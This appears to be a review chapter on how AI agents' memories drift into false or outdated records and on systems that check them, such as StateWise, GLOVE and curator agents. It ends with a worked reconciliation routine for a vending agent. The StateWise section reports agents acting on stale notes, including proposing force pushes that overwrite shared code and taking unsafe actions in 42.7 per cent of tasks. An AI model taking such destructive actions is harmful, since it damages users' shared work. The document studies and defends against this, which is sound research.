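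The result follows almost directly from Lam and colleagues' assumptions that no single rewriting adds more than ε to the error and that each reconciliation brings the error back down to a fixed level. They measure neither, and they list the limit on drift among the hypotheses that future experiments should test. One invented payment account could violate the first assumption, and an agent that makes forced entries would violate the second. The comparison with ordinary notes is also weaker than it looks, because Tε is only an upper bound on the error and some errors may cancel out.

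Choosing how often to reconcile requires a cost for checking, which the theorem doesn't include. Without one, the best choice would be to reconcile after every rewriting, because a smaller N always lowers the limit. If each reconciliation costs K and each unit of error costs c per step, the average cost per step is K/N + cεN/2. This has the same form as the cost of the vending owner's checks, so the best N is √(2K/(cε)).

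A larger problem is that the log contains only what the agent observed. Lam and colleagues distinguish the log from the ideal truth in their formulas, but reconciliation can use only the log. Suppose a supplier's email, stored in the log, reports a delivery of 100 cans, but only 90 arrived. If the agent's notes later change to 90, perhaps because somebody counted the cans but the count never reached the log, reconciliation will change them back to 100 every N rewritings, and each correction will count as a success under the theorem.

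The same difficulty arises when the world changes. SSGM rejects new notes that contradict a protected set of core facts, which could keep out an invented claim but also a customer's new address. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that telling drift from a genuine update is an unsolved problem. Checking the log can't solve this, because an observation may have been accurate when it was logged but be out of date now.

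## Checking and repairing an agent's records before it acts

ERRAND and the interval formula estimate when a record is worth checking. An agent can also wait until it is about to act, then check only the records that action depends on. Researchers have mostly tested this on coding agents, which write and change software and can read its true state in seconds.

### False records in real coding sessions

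In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) first looked for the problem in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. A language model searched the sessions for chains of events in which an agent relied on an earlier fact, other evidence contradicted it, and something visibly went wrong. The model proposed 60 chains, and the researchers kept the 40 whose quoted passages and order of events proved accurate.

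The audit reports these chains as candidates. It relied on a model's reading of the sessions, mostly covered one family of agents, and did not prove that the outdated fact caused each failure. It therefore shows that the problem occurs in real work, but not that outdated facts cause 40 per cent of sessions to fail.

In a typical case, an agent has a note that a branch (a separate line of work on the code) is unprotected, but the project has since protected it. The agent proposes a force push, which would overwrite the shared version with its own. A safeguard could block the command, but the outdated note would remain, and the agent might propose another force push in its next task. Peng and colleagues built StateWise to correct the note as well.

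### From a proposed action back to the record

StateWise starts when an agent proposes an action that would change something outside its own notes. It then goes through five steps:

1. It finds the records that matter. It removes or changes one record at a time, has the agent plan again, and sees whether the proposed action changes. If the result is unclear and the action could have serious consequences, it keeps the record on the list.
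2. It verifies those records. It looks at each one's source, age and scope, and at any newer evidence that conflicts with it. If that doesn't settle the matter, it reads the current state with a tool that can't change anything. If only a person can know the answer, such as what the developer wants, it asks the developer.
3. It corrects false records, but only where the evidence applies. Evidence about one branch doesn't change the notes on other branches. The old value stays on file with the reason for the change, as it does when a bookkeeper makes a reversing entry.
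4. The agent plans again from the corrected records.
5. StateWise checks the new plan against the records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If the plan fails, or a record it depends on is still in doubt, the agent stops.

Suppose the vending agent's notes show 8 cans in stock, and it proposes to order 100 more. Changing the stock figure to 108 would change the size of the order, but removing the supplier's phone number wouldn't, so only the stock figure is worth checking before the agent decides how much to buy.

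This test can miss false records that support each other. If one note records that 100 cans arrived and another records that the machine holds 108, the agent may make the same decision from either note alone. Removing one note then doesn't change the decision, and StateWise could classify both as irrelevant. Peng and colleagues tested only cases with a single defective record, and say that later studies should look at records that interact.

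### How well the repairs worked

The main test had 150 coding tasks, of which 125 required an action and 25 required the agent to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol did the planning. The researchers changed one record in the agent's memory and kept everything else the same:

| Record in memory | Tasks handled correctly | Required actions completed | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
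| False | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| False, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Deleting a doubtful record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still needed the missing fact to do its work. When the agent had to get each action approved, it took no unsafe actions but completed only 23.2 per cent of the required ones.

StateWise did better with a false record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one. The false record lowered the ordinary agent's score by 42 percentage points, and StateWise raised it by almost 55. About 13 points of the gain must therefore have come from something other than undoing the error, such as the extra planning, the developer's answers or the final check.

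Telling agents to check for themselves worked poorly. In another comparison, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect its workspace and refresh its information, but let it choose what to inspect and when. It refreshed something in 105 of the 150 tasks, but handled 42.0 per cent of all 150 correctly, compared with 88.7 per cent for StateWise. Either the agent often looked at the wrong thing, or it saw the right fact and didn't change its plan.

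The researchers also removed one part of StateWise at a time from the main test:

| Part removed | Fall in tasks handled correctly (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Verifying the records | 78.7 |
| Storing the corrections | 76.7 |
| Finding the records that matter | 53.3 |
| Tying evidence to the right record and scope | 27.3 |
| Planning again | 2.7 |
| The final check | 2.7 |

Without verification or stored corrections, the agent completed none of the required actions, which is worse than the ordinary agent did without StateWise. This is probably because the remaining steps block any action whose records are still in doubt. A business that adds a check without a way to resolve the problems it finds may also end up with an agent that fails to act. Removing the search for records also disabled the steps that depend on it, so the agent scored close to the ordinary agent in that test.

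The corrections lasted across tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and the workspace after each task and kept only the agent's memory. Agents that began with a false record handled 92.7 per cent of the last three tasks correctly with StateWise, compared with 1.0 per cent without it.

Peng and colleagues define measures for the number of model calls, tokens and questions to the user, but give no figures for any of them in their text. The method could use many calls and tokens, because each record it tests requires another round of planning. An agent with ten candidate records might have to plan ten more times before it acted. The developer's answers were also simulated, and a real developer might take hours to reply or misremember the answer.

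### Waiting for a surprise

*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) presents a system for agents in changing environments. The system checks a memory after an action instead of before it. The agent stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. When it takes the same action in a similar situation, GLOVE compares the new result with the stored ones. If enough new results in a row are rare among the stored ones, GLOVE repeats the action to collect fresh results. It then deletes the contradicted memories and stores the new results.

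If an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. Otherwise Yin and Du give a number of repetitions, α, that guarantees a reliable estimate:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

K is the number of possible results, ε is the largest accepted total error in the estimated probabilities, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that error. Suppose a supplier either delivers on time or doesn't, so K is 2. To estimate the chance of each result to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the vending agent would set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.05. The formula gives 220 orders. At four cans a day, an order of 100 cans lasts 25 days, so the experiment would take 15 years. The formula is cautious, so fewer orders would often be enough, but a small business still couldn't learn about a supplier this way.

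GLOVE works much better where actions are easy to repeat. In the game FrozenLake, an agent must cross a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. A GPT-4o agent with an ordinary memory succeeded in 85 per cent of its rounds, but in none after the researchers moved the holes. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 80 per cent before the change, 75 per cent after it and 80 per cent after another change. Each figure comes from only 20 rounds.

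The same game shows how a false memory can prevent the experience that would correct it. Some agents remembered that moving down from one square led into a hole. The researchers later made that move safe, but an agent that kept only its latest result for each move never tried it again in 381 moves. Phantom stock persists in the same way. GLOVE's basic trigger depends on a surprising result, so it can't help with an action that the agent avoids. Yin and Du report that GLOVE overcame this problem by deliberately testing memories it identified as possibly out of date.

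They also tested a version of the agent that cleared its memory at regular intervals, which removed true memories along with false ones. Each method had 310 moves after the first change. GLOVE used 30 of them for checks and still completed 31 rounds, while the agent that regularly cleared its memory, the best of the six alternatives, completed 18.

When repeating an action would be costly or dangerous, GLOVE hides the contradicted memory and waits for evidence from ordinary work. In FrozenLake, waiting delayed its recovery from round 26 to round 32 after the first change, and from round 45 to round 54 after the second. In a business the delay could matter more, and the first unexpected result may already have cost money. GLOVE cannot detect a false memory that never produces a visible result.

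### Testing a lesson before storing it

Checking records before they enter an agent's memory can keep false ones from doing harm. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, a Microsoft study, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent, the curator, write the memory. The agent that does the work can read the memory but can't change it. After each task, the curator reads what happened, proposes a lesson and tests it on live data with read-only tools. It then stores, corrects or drops the lesson. Suresh and colleagues call this environment-probing curation.

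The arrangement is a form of segregation of duties. One weakness, which Project Vend's manager also had, is that both agents run on the same model and may make the same mistakes. But the curator gets its evidence from the live data, which doesn't contain those mistakes.

The main test had 40 questions about a database. After question 20, the researchers renamed some of its tables without telling the agents. A curator that couldn't query the database kept a lesson that began "Use attrs_g3", even though no table had that name any more. Another curator, which could query the database, stored the new name, product_attributes_g3.

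| | Questions answered correctly | Queries per question | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% ± 4 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| Memory without tests | 70% ± 16 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| Memory with tests | 73% ± 5 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

Almost all of the rise from 39 to 73 per cent that Suresh and colleagues emphasise comes from giving the agent a memory. Testing the lessons added three points, which could be chance because each version was run only five times. On 90 consulting tasks drawn from six collections of documents, testing improved the average score for five of the collections, but the margins of error again overlapped.

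The costs in the table leave out the curator's own work, so we can't tell from them whether the tests saved money overall. The curator also received a grade after each question, and some of its lessons quoted the correct answer. The vending agent would rarely get such help, because nobody tells it how many cans it should have ordered. A lesson can also become false between passing its test and being used by an agent.

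### Checking each new belief against the evidence

Some false beliefs contradict what the agent has already seen, so it can find them without looking again. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for doing this called Progression of States. The agent works from a structured list of its current beliefs instead of rereading its whole history. The list covers the things that matter to the task, their condition and how they are related, with a source and confidence level for each belief. It also shows what the agent still has to find out or do.

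After each action, the agent drafts an update to the list. A checker called the Belief Sentinel looks for entries that contradict one another, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and for entries that the evidence doesn't support. The agent considers the checker's objections and revises the draft.

The system also detects when an agent is stuck. Over a window of recent steps, it calculates

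health = 1 − p × max(s, r)

where p is the share of unfinished items that stayed unfinished throughout, s is the share of steps without progress, and r measures how often the same situation came back. It does this separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the worse result. If the vending agent told its assistant five times to load cans that hadn't arrived, the item would stay unfinished (p = 1) with no progress (s = 1), so health would be zero. The system would then steer the agent away from the failed command and towards new evidence or a different action.

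Luo and colleagues tested the system with three models on four sets of tasks, and it had the best overall score every time. These are the results for Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Tasks | Agent with its full history | Progression of States | Without the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.9% |
| Tasks with very long inputs | 43.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% |
| Diagnosing software faults | 24.3% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
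| Diagnosing patients | 38.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The consistency check helped most with the chores, where the agent's own actions keep changing the world. It made almost no difference to the medical cases, where the patient's condition presumably stays the same while the agent investigates.

To reach this accuracy on the software faults, the system used five times as many tokens as the agent with its full history. The checker accounted for 46 per cent of the system's tokens. It ran on the same model as the agent and had only the evidence that the agent had already collected. If a supplier wrongly emailed that the cans had arrived, a belief based on that email would be consistent with the evidence and would pass the check.

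### Looking before ordering in a simulated supermarket

None of these four systems ran a business in its main tests. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days, and recorded what the agents looked up before they acted.

The models used three common kinds of agent software. With ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. With Reflection, it reviews its results and writes down lessons, and with Plan-and-Act, it makes a plan and then carries it out. Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run, which used ReAct for four models, Plan-and-Act for two and Reflection for one. GPT-5.5 ran only with ReAct because of the cost. The results therefore can't show which software is best.

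For every order and price change, the researchers checked whether the agent had first looked up all the important kinds of evidence, such as stock, demand and the condition of suppliers. GPT-5.5 did so 97 per cent of the time and kept the shop open for all 180 days. Grok 4.3 never did so and lasted 58 days. The comparison doesn't prove that looking up the evidence kept the shop open, because a model that checks more may also be better at setting prices.

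GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, the highest of any model but less than its opening budget of 30,000. A program with fixed rules and access to hidden data finished with 131,510. Agents often chose the cheapest supplier and gave too little weight to returns caused by poor quality. As in STOCKTAKE, they could make poor decisions even with the right information.

None of the main experiments in these five papers adds or removes a scheduled reconciliation step in a simulated business. We therefore don't know whether such a step would raise an agent's profit, or by how much.

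### A routine for the vending agent

The four systems would catch the mistake of recording an undelivered order as delivered at different times, and each could miss it:

| System | When it would check the note "100 cans delivered" | Evidence | When it could miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateWise | Before an action that depends on the note | The delivery log | The note leads the agent to do nothing |
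| GLOVE | After attempts to load the cans have failed | The result of trying again | The agent never tries to load them |
| Environment-probing curation | After the task, before storing the note | The delivery log | The curator sees no reason to doubt the note |
| Progression of States | When the agent first drafts the note | Emails and results it has already seen | The supplier's email is wrong |

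A simple routine for the vending business can combine several of these checks. Suppose an assistant counts each delivery, enters it in a delivery log and loads the machine, and a sensor counts the cans inside. Every morning, before the agent decides whether to order, it does the following:

1. It reads the bank balance, the delivery log and the sensor.
2. It compares them with its notes on cash, deliveries and stock.
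3. It classifies each difference as a timing difference, a missing entry, a false note or unexplained.
4. It corrects the notes where the evidence explains the difference, and keeps the old figure with the date and the reason.
5. If any difference is still unexplained, it holds the order and asks a person to look.
6. Otherwise it decides what to order from the corrected notes.

The agent has to run this routine even on days when it doesn't expect to order. If it ran the routine only after deciding to order, a note that wrongly showed a full machine would prevent both the order and the check.

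Suppose the owner has corrected the records to $515 and 30 cans. The machine then sells 22 cans, and the owner banks the $44, which leaves $559 and 8 cans. On Tuesday morning the agent pays $100 for another 100 cans, due on Thursday. The machine sells its last 8 cans on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the $16 stays in the coin box. The bank takes another $5 fee. On Thursday morning the agent assumes the delivery has arrived and adds 100 cans to its notes.

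| | Agent's notes | Evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $475 | The bank shows $454 | $16 is in the coin box (timing difference) and the $5 fee is missing from the notes (missing entry) |
| Delivery | 100 cans arrived | The log shows no delivery | The agent recorded the expected date as the arrival (false note) |
| Cans in the machine | 100 | The sensor shows 0 | The same false note |

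The agent enters the fee, which brings its cash record to $470 ($454 in the bank and $16 in the coin box). It changes the stock to zero and the delivery to "100 cans expected today, not yet confirmed". Every difference now has an explanation, so the agent doesn't need to hold anything. It doesn't order more because 100 cans are on their way, but it asks the supplier when they will arrive.

The false note would have done little harm if the cans came that afternoon, but if the supplier had lost the order, the note would have kept showing 100 cans and the agent would have stopped reordering. With the routine, the agent sees every morning that the delivery still hasn't come.

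Now suppose the log shows that 100 cans arrived on Thursday afternoon. By Friday morning the machine has sold four, but the sensor shows 86 instead of 96. Nothing in the bank account or the log explains the missing ten. The agent should record them as unexplained, hold any order and ask the assistant to count the cans. The delay costs nothing while the machine holds about three weeks' supply. If the machine might be almost empty, the agent should ask for a count at once, because each day of waiting could cost another $4.

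### When the sensor is wrong

The routine can cope with a faulty sensor if its reading conflicts with other evidence. Suppose the machine holds 30 cans, the notes are correct, and the sensor reports zero. The machine then sells four cans, which an empty machine couldn't do. The agent should leave its notes alone, hold the order and ask somebody to check the machine. If it trusted the sensor and wrote off the 30 cans as stolen, it would be making a forced entry in its records and would probably spend $100 on cans that the business didn't need yet.

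The routine fails when a faulty reading agrees with the notes. Suppose the machine holds 10 cans, and both the notes and the sensor show 10. That night a thief forces the machine open, takes all the cans and damages the sensor, which keeps reporting 10.

| | Agent's notes | Evidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans on the first morning | 10 | The sensor shows 10 | 0 |
| Cans a week later | 10 | The sensor shows 10 | 0 |

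The bank balance and the delivery log also match the notes, since the thief took no money and no delivery was due, so the agent finds no difference to classify and confirms a false record every morning. It doesn't order, because the recorded stock of 10 is above the reorder point of 8. Reading the sensor more often would give the same answer. StateWise or a curator would make the same mistake if it used the sensor to verify the stock.

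The missing sales are the only evidence of the theft. After one full day without a sale, the agent should ask the assistant to open the machine, even though all its records agree.
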